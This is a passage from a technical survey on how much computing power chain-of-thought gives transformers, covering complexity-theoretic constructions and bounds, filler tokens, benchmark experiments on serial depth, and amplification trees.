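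Simulating a Turing machine that runs for t steps takes t tokens, plus one for each output symbol. A chain that evaluates an equivalent circuit would be somewhat longer, because a circuit that simulates t steps has on the order of t log t gates.

### Assumptions about attention, precision and position

Both constructions prove only that suitable weights exist, and both idealise the transformer, though in different ways. Merrill and Sabharwal make four assumptions.

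Their transformer uses saturated attention, which divides all weight equally among the positions with the highest score. Real models use softmax, which leaves some weight on every position. Multiplying all scores by a large constant brings softmax closer to saturated attention. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) shows that the remaining error over n positions is at most 2n × e^(−β), where β is the gap between the best score and the next. The hashes of cells 99 and 100 have a gap of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Under this bound, keeping the error below 1% over just 100 positions would require multiplying the scores by about two billion. The gap shrinks with the fourth power of the distance from the start of the tape, so longer computations need much larger constants.

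The precision must also grow with the logarithm of the total length of prompt and chain. Deployed models have fixed precision, which becomes inadequate even at short lengths. Li and colleagues note that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 has no number between 256 and 258, so a model that uses it cannot spread attention evenly over 257 tokens. The Turing-machine construction relies on averages computed with evenly spread attention.

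A third assumption concerns layer normalisation. Standard models normalise the whole vector before each part of a layer, but the hash has to normalise four chosen numbers on their own. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore let the network first pick out those numbers with a linear map, and call this projected pre-norm. Chiang pointed out to them that an earlier version of their paper did not match standard transformers on this point. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn in their survey that the way a proof models layer normalisation can drastically change what a transformer can compute.

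The construction also needs strict causal masking, which lets a position attend to earlier positions but not to itself. If a position could attend to itself, the search for earlier visits to a cell would always find the current position, because its hash matches itself perfectly.

Li and colleagues need none of this. They use softmax attention and a constant number of bits. They first leave out layer normalisation, then show that the construction still works with it if they replace each original entry with four entries of +1 and −1 that sum to zero.

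Li and colleagues make the strong assumption that the position vectors can contain an entire circuit. The model then needs a separate vector for every gate, and it cannot learn the vector for a position that never came up in training, so it cannot handle longer inputs. They respond that some real models, such as the early GPT series, do learn a separate vector for each position, and that developers tend to use larger models for longer inputs. This makes it less strange to use different networks for different lengths, but it does not explain how a circuit would get into the position vectors. Most newer models mark positions with a fixed formula, which cannot contain a circuit.

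### Low precision and softmax together

Brösamle and Eckstein remove most of these assumptions. They simulate a Turing machine with ordinary softmax attention and causal masking, rounded numbers, and position vectors that contain only the position in binary. However, the number of layers and the length of the vectors grow with the logarithm of the longest computation the model has to handle.

The main change is that every entry of every vector is −1, 0 or 1. Each position is written in binary, with one entry per digit, instead of as a single fraction such as 1/5. The dot products behind the attention scores are then whole numbers, so the highest score always exceeds the next by a clear margin, and moderate weights are enough to make softmax select the right token. Small errors remain after each attention step, and an extra feed-forward network removes them by moving any entry within 1/4 of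 −1, 0 or 1 back to that value.

The network also has to find the machine's head without averaging. If positions have r binary digits, the network writes out the head's position after every r steps. To get the current position, it starts from the last written position and adds the moves since then, one layer at a time. It then finds the latest symbol in that cell by binary search, which takes about r more layers. Writing out the positions lengthens the chain only by a constant factor.

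The table compares the three constructions for a machine that takes t steps, where T is the largest number of steps the model must handle. The entries omit constant factors.

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Layers | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Softmax | Constant | Constant | T (log T)² | t log t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Saturated | log T | Constant | Constant | t |
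| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | log log T | log T | (log T)³ | t |

Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for their construction up to about 10^38 tokens. They find that rounding can break the earlier logarithmic-precision constructions at short lengths, even with 32-bit numbers. Their own network still has to grow as chains get longer, though slowly. They know of one construction that works with softmax and a single network of fixed size, but it needs exponentially many tokens.

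When a model fails on long chains, Merrill and Sabharwal's proof suggests using more precise numbers, while Brösamle and Eckstein's suggests using a larger network. To compare these remedies, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a search with backtracking, with chains of up to 16,384 tokens. A six-layer model began to fail well before that length. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but an eight-layer model did well over the whole range. The experiment covered only one task and small models. Training the six-layer model for longer also helped somewhat, so depth may not have been the only limit.

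## How computing power grows with the number of tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that t tokens are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. A transformer might do more with the same t tokens, because each forward pass processes all the text so far and does far more computation than one Turing-machine step. To find out how much more, researchers need upper bounds on what a chain of a given length can compute.

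### Time and memory bounds

CoT(t) is the class of problems that some fixed transformer can decide by writing at most on the order of t(n) tokens for an input of length n. "On the order of" means up to a constant factor. TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine can decide in that many steps, and SPACE(s) those it can decide with s cells of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n),

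and that, up to logarithmic factors,

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

A ⊆ B means that every problem in class A is also in class B. The result TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) depends on the idealised attention and normalisation used in the Turing-machine construction, but the two upper bounds also hold without them.

The upper bounds come from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine, which can store the key and value vectors of every token and go through all of them at each pass. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 9,000 require 10,000 passes over at most 10,000 key-value pairs each, or at most 100 million pairs for each attention head. The numbers have only about log n bits, so the arithmetic adds at most logarithmic factors.

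To save memory, the machine can store only the tokens and discard the vectors. A single pass is in TC0, and the machine can solve any problem in TC0 with memory proportional to log n. It therefore recomputes each pass from the beginning, writes down the new token and erases its intermediate work. This is slow, but it needs only t cells for the chain and about log n for the current pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal note that improving either the memory bound or the lower bound TIME(t) by more than a factor of log t would be a fundamental advance in complexity theory. The upper bound on time is looser. A chain of n² tokens is enough for any computation that takes n² steps but not for one that needs much more than n⁴, and nobody knows where the limit lies between the two.

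These bounds give a different picture for each rate at which the chain grows:

| Tokens for an input of length n | Enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| log n | No known problem that a single pass cannot solve | L |
| n | All regular languages, and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time | Context-sensitive languages; about n² time |
| n² | Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets | About n⁴ time |
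| Any polynomial | Everything in P | P |

With a linear chain, the transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states by writing the state after each symbol and then one more token for the answer. For the cups, this means one token per shuffle. The memory bound limits linear chains to problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the input, all of which are context-sensitive languages. Linear chains probably cannot handle all context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as the grammar of a programming language. If they could, a computer could parse all of these languages in about n² steps, which is faster than the best known method, at about n^2.37.

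With a chain of n^c tokens, a transformer can solve any problem that takes n^c steps, but none that takes much more than n^(2c). Both bounds are polynomial, so transformers with polynomially long chains can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They also point out that running a large model for so many forward passes is likely to be intractable. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a chain of n³ tokens is a billion tokens long.

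### Very short chains

Li and colleagues found a tighter limit for logarithmic chains. Suppose a model writes ten tokens that are each 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can test them all at the same time. For each candidate, it checks whether the transformer would have written each token given the ones before it. The whole candidate is available from the start, so the circuit can check all its tokens in parallel. Exactly one candidate passes, and the circuit outputs that candidate's answer.

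A chain of log₂ n binary tokens has n candidates, so the circuit stays polynomial in size and constant in depth. Logarithmic chains therefore stay in AC0 with constant precision and, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, in TC0 with logarithmic precision. The argument fails for n binary tokens because there would be 2^n candidates. AC0 circuits cannot compose permutations of five objects, but linear chains can. This proves, without relying on any conjecture, that linear chains are stronger than logarithmic ones at constant precision.

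Ten tokens can still help an actual model. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10^51 possible chains of ten tokens, so no real circuit could test them all. A 40-layer model that writes ten tokens gains up to 400 serial layers, which may be enough to answer a particular question. The theorem only rules out using chains of logarithmic length to solve a problem outside TC0 at every input length.

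### A separate network for each length

Li and colleagues' construction uses a different network for each input length, so chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P/poly, a larger class than P. These are the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, even if no single program can generate all the circuits.

P/poly contains problems that no computer can solve. One example is deciding, given an input of length n, whether the nth program in a fixed list of all programs ever stops. The answer depends only on n, so for each length a trivial circuit can output the correct bit. But no program can work out all of these bits, so no program can produce all the circuits.

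P/poly's extra power comes from what the designer builds into each network, not from the tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's result uses one set of weights for all input lengths, so it is closer to a model trained once and then used on prompts of many lengths.

### A hierarchy of chain lengths

The bounds so far do not show that every increase in length helps. Perhaps any problem that takes n² tokens could also be solved with n if somebody found a cleverer chain. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that this is not so. For any reasonable function r(n) that is at least n, and for every ε above 0,

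CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε)),

where ⊊ means that the class on the right is strictly larger. For example, there are problems that transformers can solve with on the order of n^1.01 tokens but not with on the order of n.

The time hierarchy theorem, a result of this type from 1965, shows that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have slightly more time. Its proof uses a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine, simulates it and gives the opposite answer. Le and colleagues see no natural way for one transformer to read and simulate another, so they use Turing machines as an intermediate step.

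When t is at least n, the time bound on chains is below t³. The simulations in the two directions therefore give

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊆ CoT(t³) ⊆ TIME(t⁹) ⊆ CoT(t⁹).

A model can solve more problems with t⁹ chain-of-thought tokens than with t. If CoT(t) and CoT(t⁹) were equal, every class between them would be equal too, including TIME(t³) and TIME(t⁹), which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

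Rounding the time bound up to t³ makes the exponent larger than necessary. With the original bound of about t², the same reasoning separates t tokens from t^2.1, or from any power above 2. But it cannot separate n tokens from n², because the Turing machine takes quadratic time to simulate attention. Le and colleagues get the exponent below 2 with padding, a classical technique that lengthens inputs with meaningless symbols.

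Suppose, for contradiction, that n tokens could do everything that n² tokens can. Take any problem that a transformer solves with n³ tokens. Ignoring constant factors, an input of length 100 takes a million tokens. Add 1,000 stars to the input, making its length 1,100. A million is less than the square of 1,100, so n² tokens are enough to solve the padded problem. By the assumption, some other transformer S can solve it with about 1,100 tokens.

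A transformer that receives the original 100 symbols can write the 1,000 stars itself and then continue as S would. It needs about 2,100 tokens in total, well below 100² = 10,000. So n² tokens can do everything that n³ tokens can, and by the assumption, n tokens can as well. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 3 to 5, and then from 5 to 9. But n tokens cannot do everything that n⁹ tokens can, so the assumption is false. Smaller gaps take more rounds, with ten needed when starting from n^1.01.

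Most of the proof shows how to make transformers handle the stars correctly. Attention normally spreads over every token, so the stars would disturb the original calculation. Le and colleagues add layers that check the padding, hide it from later tokens and copy the vector of the last real symbol to the last star, so the chain starts as it would have without padding. Like Merrill and Sabharwal, they assume saturated attention and logarithmic precision.

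The theorem proves that some problems need the extra tokens, but it doesn't identify a familiar one. Nobody has shown that multiplying the length by a power of log n always helps. Padding makes an input longer, so it doesn't work for chains shorter than the input, although Le and colleagues expect a similar hierarchy there.

### Doubling the number of tokens

Computing power grows in proportion to the length of the chain when measured by the number of serial steps available or by the number of Turing-machine steps that the construction can guarantee.

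No theorem shows that transformers can solve more problems with 2n chain-of-thought tokens than with n. The definition of CoT(t) rules out such a theorem because it ignores constant factors, so CoT(n) and CoT(2n) are the same class. Ignoring constant factors is reasonable because a model with a larger vocabulary could record two steps of a calculation in one token, halving the length of the chain without doing less computation. A model with fixed weights may still need twice as many tokens for twice as many steps.

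A result by Li and colleagues comes closer to exact proportion. If vector size can grow polynomially with the input length n and precision grows with log n, chains of T tokens can solve the same problems as circuits of about T + 1 gates, where each gate can compute any function in TC0. Each token adds one gate, and the forward pass that gives the answer accounts for the extra one. This equivalence also holds only up to a constant factor.

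The network's width, meaning the length of its vectors, also matters. Li and colleagues prove that, for chains of n^k tokens with any fixed k, networks of polynomial width can solve strictly more problems than networks of width log n. If the chain's length can be any polynomial in n, the difference disappears, because a narrow network can compensate by writing more tokens.

### Minimum chain lengths for particular problems

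For a specific problem, one would like to know the shortest chain that works. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove such minimums for transformers in which each attention head copies from a single position, the one with the highest score. Their bounds do not depend on any conjecture and are close to the best chains they could construct:

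| Problem | Minimum length | Length that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether N bits contain an odd number of 1s | N | N |
| Find the middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers | N | N log N, for the whole product |
| Find the median of N numbers | N | N |
| Decide whether a route connects two of V points with E one-way links | E log V | E log V |

The entries omit constant factors. The school method of multiplication would take about N² tokens, so Amiri and colleagues needed a faster method, based on the Fourier transform, to reach N log N.

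Some functions of N bits can be computed with far fewer than N chain-of-thought tokens, even if each head can copy from only one position, because the whole input determines which position a head selects. For example, a single head can decide whether all N bits are 1 by searching for a 0, with no chain of thought.

To rule out similar shortcuts for deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even, Amiri and colleagues fix some of the input bits in advance to draw the attention heads to them. They prove that fixing a small fraction of the bits can leave each vector in the network dependent on at most a constant number of free bits. Suppose that 900,000 of a million bits remain free and that fixing another 100 determines any one token of the chain. For a chain of 1,000 tokens, fixing at most 100,000 more bits then determines every token, including the answer. At least 800,000 bits are still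 free, and flipping any one of them should change the answer, but the answer is already determined. The chain must therefore grow in proportion to the input.

By the same reasoning, these transformers need no chain to recognize a regular language in AC0, but they need on the order of N chain tokens for any other regular language. Composing permutations of five objects is outside AC0, so tracking the cups requires a linear chain in this model, even though composing the permutations in pairs takes only about log₂ N rounds. A network with a fixed number of layers has to use tokens for much of the work that a deeper network could do in parallel.

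Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to write the running parity (odd or even) after each of up to 500 bits. The models still succeeded when the training chains kept only every second or third step, but failed when they kept many fewer. Chains can therefore be somewhat shorter than one token per bit, which is consistent with a bound that ignores constant factors. On networks of 5 to 35 points, models with a full chain found routes perfectly, while models without one did no better than chance except on very small networks.

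The theorem does not apply directly to transformers with softmax attention. Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, and some softmax transformers can in principle compute parity without a chain of thought. In practice, models struggle to learn parity on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues cite earlier work by Hahn and Rofin, which attributes this to the task's sensitivity. Because every bit affects the answer, small changes to the correct weights ruin the result. It is still unknown whether softmax transformers could learn much shorter chains for these problems.

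### Filler tokens

Identical filler tokens, such as dots, carry no intermediate results, so they add no serial depth. Even so, Goyal et al. (2024) and Pfau et al. (2024) reported that models can do better on some tasks when given a row of them before answering.

Filler tokens do add parallel width, because each one gives the network another column of vectors in which to work on a different part of the problem. The connectivity procedure that needs n³ blank tokens uses them this way, to test many possible connections at once. Pfau and colleagues had left open how much computing power this adds. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that with polynomially many filler tokens, fixed-depth transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Filler therefore lets a single pass solve every problem within its existing upper bound, but does not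 raise that bound.

To solve problems beyond this limit, the network needs depth from a source other than filler. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* also considers models that run their vectors through the same layers repeatedly without writing tokens. With polynomially many filler tokens and on the order of (log n)^d repetitions, these models solve exactly the problems in TC^d, whose circuits have majority gates and depth proportional to (log n)^d. The repetitions provide the circuit depth, and the filler provides the circuit size. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), constant precision lowers the limit to AC^d, the corresponding class without majority gates, while many other architectural details don't affect it.

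Amiri and colleagues prove that a hard-attention transformer can compute parity with N tokens if they contain the running parities, but needs more than any polynomial in N if they are all dots. The models they trained with dots did not succeed on longer inputs than before. Li and colleagues use their theory to explain a 2022 experiment in which a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered immediately.

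Even tokens that depend on earlier ones can fail to add power if the model cannot keep track of them. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied models that have fixed precision and no information about position, and that use one part to read the prompt and another to write the output. These models can recognise only properties that depend on how often each token occurs in the prompt, counted up to a fixed maximum. They can check whether a symbol occurs exactly five times, but they cannot track the shuffled cups, because the order of the shuffles matters. If such a model never stops writing, its output eventually repeats in a loop that contains each token at most once.

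## Measured gains on serial tasks

The proofs don't show whether training finds suitable weights, or how much a chain of thought helps with the questions people ask language models.

### Small transformers trained with and without a chain

Li and colleagues tested their theory on four tasks. In modular addition, the model adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, such as 7. In permutation composition, it works out the final order of a set of items, such as cups, after a series of rearrangements. In iterated squaring, it repeatedly squares a number r, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime p each time. With r = 3 and p = 101, the first four results are 9, 81, 97 and 16. In circuit evaluation, it gives the value of the last gate in a list of logic gates.

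Modular addition is in TC0, so a shallow network should be able to compute it. The other three tasks presumably need a depth that grows with the input.

For each task and each input length, Li and colleagues trained new transformers from random weights. They varied the number of layers and kept the vectors at 512 entries. Training ran for up to a million steps on batches of 64 freshly generated examples, so a model could not succeed by memorising a fixed training set. They trained the models in three ways:

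- Without a chain, the model learned to give only the final answer.
- With a chain, it learned to write out the running results one by one, and each result became input for the next step.
- With hints, it learned to give the same running results at the positions of the input tokens, but it never read them back.

For example, the running totals of 3, 5 and 6 modulo 7 are 3, 1 and 0. A model with a chain of thought writes 3, reads it, writes 1, reads that and writes 0. A model with hints learns to output 3 at the first number, 1 at the second and 0 at the third, all in one forward pass.

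The hints help separate the effect of extra serial steps from the effect of extra correct answers during training. A chain provides both. For a list of 20 numbers, the model learns from 20 running results instead of one final answer. Hints provide the same extra answers without the extra serial steps, so they would work as well as a chain if the extra answers explained the whole gain.

On the three harder tasks, models with hints did better than models trained on the final answer alone, but models with a chain always did better still, and the difference was largest in the shallowest networks. On the cups task, models without a chain mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. On iterated squaring, a model with a chain needed only one layer to get a perfect score.

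These scores slightly understate the model's accuracy with a chain of thought. To save computation, Li and colleagues showed the model the correct chain and counted a success only if it would have predicted every token in it. A model that made a mistake halfway but still reached the right answer would have counted as a failure.

On modular addition, shallow models with hints did well at moderate input lengths, and one layer was enough to determine whether a sum was odd or even. But chain of thought gave much better results on long inputs. A lack of serial depth is unlikely to be the reason, because the task does not need depth that grows with the input. More likely, adding two small numbers many times is easier to learn than summing a whole list at once.

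Some of the failures without a chain may also reflect training more than architecture. Iterated squaring is believed to have no parallel shortcut when the modulus is the product of two large primes, but Li and colleagues used single primes below 1,000, for which Fermat's little theorem gives a shortcut by reducing the exponent. Merrill and Sabharwal's six-layer models of the same width handled about 23 permutations in one pass. The models that scored 20% may therefore not have reached the limit of what their layers could compute.

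### Three language models on five benchmarks

A chain of thought clearly matters on some of the usual benchmarks, even though nobody designed them to have a known serial depth and language models bring a great deal of knowledge to the questions. As Kurtulush recounts, Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that a six-billion-parameter model with a chain of thought solved 20.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps. When they trained it to give only the answer, it solved 5.2%.

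Kurtulush tested three newer models that follow instructions but have no hidden reasoning phase: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH (harder mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Each model answered 800 questions per benchmark, or all 164 in HumanEval. In the direct condition, the prompt asked for the answer at once, and the software cut off the output after 32 tokens (64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval). In the chain condition, the model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

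The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first direct and then with a chain.

| Benchmark | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

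The chain added 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics benchmarks and between 0 and 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC. All three models did slightly better on MMLU with a chain, though only Qwen-7B's gain of 4.6 points was statistically significant. Kurtulush had predicted, in a plan registered before most of the data came in, that a chain would not help on MMLU and might do harm.

On HumanEval, the effect ranged from a loss of 28.7 points to a gain of 23.2. This benchmark is poor evidence about serial depth, because 256 tokens are enough to write a whole function, and each line of code can build on the lines before it. Oddly, the smaller Qwen model also beat the larger one when both wrote code directly. Kurtulush does not explain the smaller model's loss.

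Scoring errors can produce effects of this size. In an earlier draft, the program that graded MMLU and ARC took the first letter from A to D in the output as the answer. It recorded A whenever a chain went through the options in order, so chains appeared to lower accuracy severely. Another error made correct programs crash, which lowered Qwen-32B's direct score on HumanEval from 62.2% to 15.9%.

### Accuracy and the number of steps

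Averages for whole benchmarks mix differences in depth with differences in subject matter. Kurtulush therefore also sorted the questions within each benchmark, using the number of calculator steps for GSM8K and the number of equations for MATH. For Qwen-32B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain | MATH, direct | MATH, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
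| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

Accuracy falls steeply as the number of steps grows when the model answers without a chain, but hardly changes when it uses one. On GSM8K, nearly all of the fall comes after the third step. The bottom row for GSM8K covers only 14 questions, of which the model got one right without a chain and 13 with one. On MATH, chains also got longer, from an average of 558 tokens for questions with one equation to 839 for those with seven or more.

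Kurtulush gives a similar breakdown for HumanEval, but the direct scores in that breakdown are unreliable because they average 15.9%, the figure from before the correction.

The step counts measure total work more than serial depth. Finding the total price of three pens and four books takes two multiplications and one addition. That makes three steps, but neither multiplication needs the other's result, so the depth is two. Questions with more steps usually have more depth as well, so the table cannot separate the effect of depth from that of total work.

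Kurtulush's labels for whole benchmarks are looser still. Kurtulush classes GSM8K and MATH among the hardest problems in P, and MMLU and ARC in TC0. But any fixed number of arithmetic operations is in TC0, and a GSM8K problem has at most eight steps, so strictly GSM8K belongs in TC0 too. Kurtulush also assigned each benchmark a type of computation, then had another model, Gemma 2 27B, classify 964 individual questions. Chance-corrected agreement between the benchmark labels and Gemma's was 0.293, where 1 is perfect and the target was 0.7. On ARC, the labels matched for only 1.5% of the questions. These problems do not affect the step counts, which come from a separate procedure, but they leave little reason to read the benchmark results as tests of particular complexity classes.

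The direct condition has two further weaknesses. An answer of 32 tokens takes 32 forward passes, so a model could in principle include one or two intermediate results. The models may also have seen MMLU and ARC questions during training, so their high direct scores may not show that the questions are shallow. Kurtulush checked for recall on GSM8K using a version with different names and numbers. The chain still added 60 to 65 points, so the models were not just recalling answers, although the altered problems keep the original templates.

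### Which kinds of question benefit

A much larger survey found the same division between calculation and other questions. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points for symbol manipulation, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. Across all other categories, accuracy was 56.1% without a chain and 56.8% with one.

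"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 datasets with and without chain of thought. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were close to zero for common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, showed no overall improvement, so having several parts is not enough for a question to benefit. A single forward pass may be able to find a few facts in sequence, though it cannot carry out a long calculation.

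Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out to find where the gain arises. Suppose Courtney counts 48 people at a party, which is 20% too many. The plan is a short program that divides 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives the true count, 40. After writing the plan, the model had to answer immediately in one condition and worked through the plan step by step in another. In a third, a program such as a Python interpreter ran the plan.

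Models got most of the gain only when they worked through the plan's steps and wrote down the results, especially in mathematics. The external program did better still in most cases, so the chain is a rather unreliable way to run a calculation, but the chain also works where no suitable program exists.

### What models manage without a chain

Researchers have tried to measure more directly how many dependent steps a model can take before it writes anything. One approach uses questions that link two stored facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. To answer in one pass, a model must recall the year and then use it to find the country.

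A correct answer does not prove that the model worked through each step. It may have seen the actress and the country together in its training text, or guessed a country that often hosts the games. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that models can sometimes recall the fact needed for a later step directly, so a model may take fewer serial steps than the question has links.

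*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids these problems by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model might learn that an imaginary person lives in Lyon and then correctly name the person's country. This is good evidence that the network performed both steps internally, because no training text could have linked the imaginary person to France.

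When a task relies on stored facts, though, a model can fail because it recalls a fact badly. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) avoid this in *The Depth Ceiling* by putting all the information into the prompt. Their task uses a network in which several paths of equal length start from one central point. The model sees all the links and the end point of one path, and has to name the first point after the centre on that path. Since all the paths look alike from the centre, the model has to trace the right one through its whole length, so longer paths make the task deeper.

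They trained each model on paths of a single length and rewarded only correct final answers. The longest paths on which models beat chance were:

| Model | Longest path without a chain |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after further training | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, from examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Xu and colleagues tested the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 with its hidden reasoning switched off. They could not train it further, so its true limit may be higher. But their criterion is generous, because a model passes at a given length if it does detectably better than guessing for at least one number of paths, even if it is still often wrong.

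Models trained to write out the route backwards from the end point solved paths of 20 steps, the longest in the experiment, after only 20 training updates.

The low limits without a chain come from how the models were trained, not from a shortage of layers. An eight-layer network has enough layers to follow four links one at a time, and adding layers did not help. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and others in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps in one pass after training on a mixture of short and long paths. The language models that had learned five-step paths could solve paths of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. The models could represent the longer procedure, but training on long paths alone gave them no useful signal until they got every step right.

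Iterated amplification also moves from easier questions to harder ones during training, so a distilled model might reach a greater depth in one pass than a model that has to learn the hardest questions from the start, at least until it runs out of layers.

### Extra depth or extra computation

A chain of thought gives a model more serial depth, but it also increases total computation, brings the output closer to the worked solutions in the training text, and replaces one hard problem with several easy ones. What distillation can achieve depends on which of these matters most, because better training could help a model that has trouble learning a procedure but cannot add layers to a network that is too shallow.

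Extra computation is hard to rule out as the cause of the gains because every token adds some. Kurtulush accepts that the benchmark results are as consistent with extra computation as with depth. Sprague and colleagues note that a fair comparison would give the direct condition as much computation as the chain, for instance by combining the model's answers to several prompts. This would add computation in parallel without lengthening any single sequence of steps.

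Filler tokens add only parallel computation, and experiments with them have had mixed results. The plans in the experiment by Sprague and colleagues are another control. A plan written as a program can be as long as a worked solution, and the model runs a forward pass for each token. If any extra computation were enough, writing the plan should have produced most of the gain. It did not, because the program contained none of the intermediate values.

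A model can also gain serial depth without writing tokens. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly to its vectors. In one test, the model had to decide whether a route connects two points in a network. It succeeded when it repeated the layers as many times as the route had links, but did no better than chance with one fewer repetition.

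This threshold follows almost directly from the design, because a mask let information cross only one link per repetition. On a second task, the change was more gradual. After training on problems up to depth eight, the model stayed above 90% accuracy up to depth 14 if it had enough repetitions. Each repetition also adds computation, so the experiment does not fully isolate depth, but it shows that a model can take more steps without writing them out.

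### Training text and easier sub-problems

*Why think step by step?*, as summarised by sevdeawesome (2024) in *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research*, offers another explanation. It argues that chains of thought help because of how the training data is structured. Related facts tend to appear close together in text, but facts several links apart seldom do. A model may have often read that a river runs through a certain town and that the town is in a certain region, but never that the river runs through the region. A direct answer then requires a connection the model never saw, whereas a chain can connect the river to the region through the town.

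This account fits the experiments with invented facts. If GPT-4o can combine an invented fact with a real one, it has enough layers for two look-ups, so its failure with two invented facts must have some other cause. sevdeawesome also reports that models combine facts from the prompt more easily than facts from training. A chain of thought puts recalled facts into the context, so it could help even when the question needs almost no serial depth.

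It cannot explain the results for Li and colleagues' small transformers, because those models were never trained on ordinary text and each example contained all the information needed to solve it.

Easier sub-problems are the possible explanation for the gain that is hardest to separate from depth. A model given hints has as many correct answers to learn from as one that writes a chain, but it must still compute each running result from the original inputs in one pass, while the model with a chain only has to combine the previous result with the next input. Reading back a result makes the problem easier to learn and also reduces the depth each pass needs, so comparing hints with chains cannot show which effect produced the gain.

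Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems distinguishes a lack of depth from difficulty in learning, because it makes learning easier without changing the number of serial steps in a pass. In path-finding, it raised the limit for small transformers from three steps to at least 15, so much of the apparent shortage of depth was difficulty in learning. Varying the number of layers tests whether depth itself is a limit. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, longer lists of permutations required more layers even though the models had every running result to learn from, so depth does seem to limit how well they track permutations.

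Neither Kurtulush nor Sprague and colleagues ran a comparable test on large language models. Such a test would compare questions with the same number of operations but different serial depth, such as eight separate multiplications and a chain of eight in which each uses the previous result. If models answering directly scored much lower on the chain, the number of operations could not explain the difference.

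## Writing an amplification tree as one chain of thought

A model can replace a tree of separate calls with one chain of thought by writing out the whole tree, one question after another. The chain's length depends on how many questions the tree contains, but the serial depth it has to supply can be much smaller, because that depends on which questions need the answers to others.

### Tree size and the critical path

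Suppose a question splits into three sub-questions, each of those splits into three more, and so on for four levels below the original question. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. If each node takes 50 tokens to ask its sub-questions and combine the answers, the whole tree takes 6,050 tokens.

The critical path is the sequence of steps that determines the tree's serial depth. If no sub-question needs the answer to a sibling (another sub-question of the same parent), separate calls can work on all three at once. The critical path then has one node on each of the five levels, or 250 tokens in total. If each sub-question depends on the previous answer, the calls must run one after another, and the critical path is all 6,050 tokens. Many real questions probably fall in between. For example, the first two sub-questions may be independent while the third needs both answers, which gives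 a critical path of 1,550 tokens.

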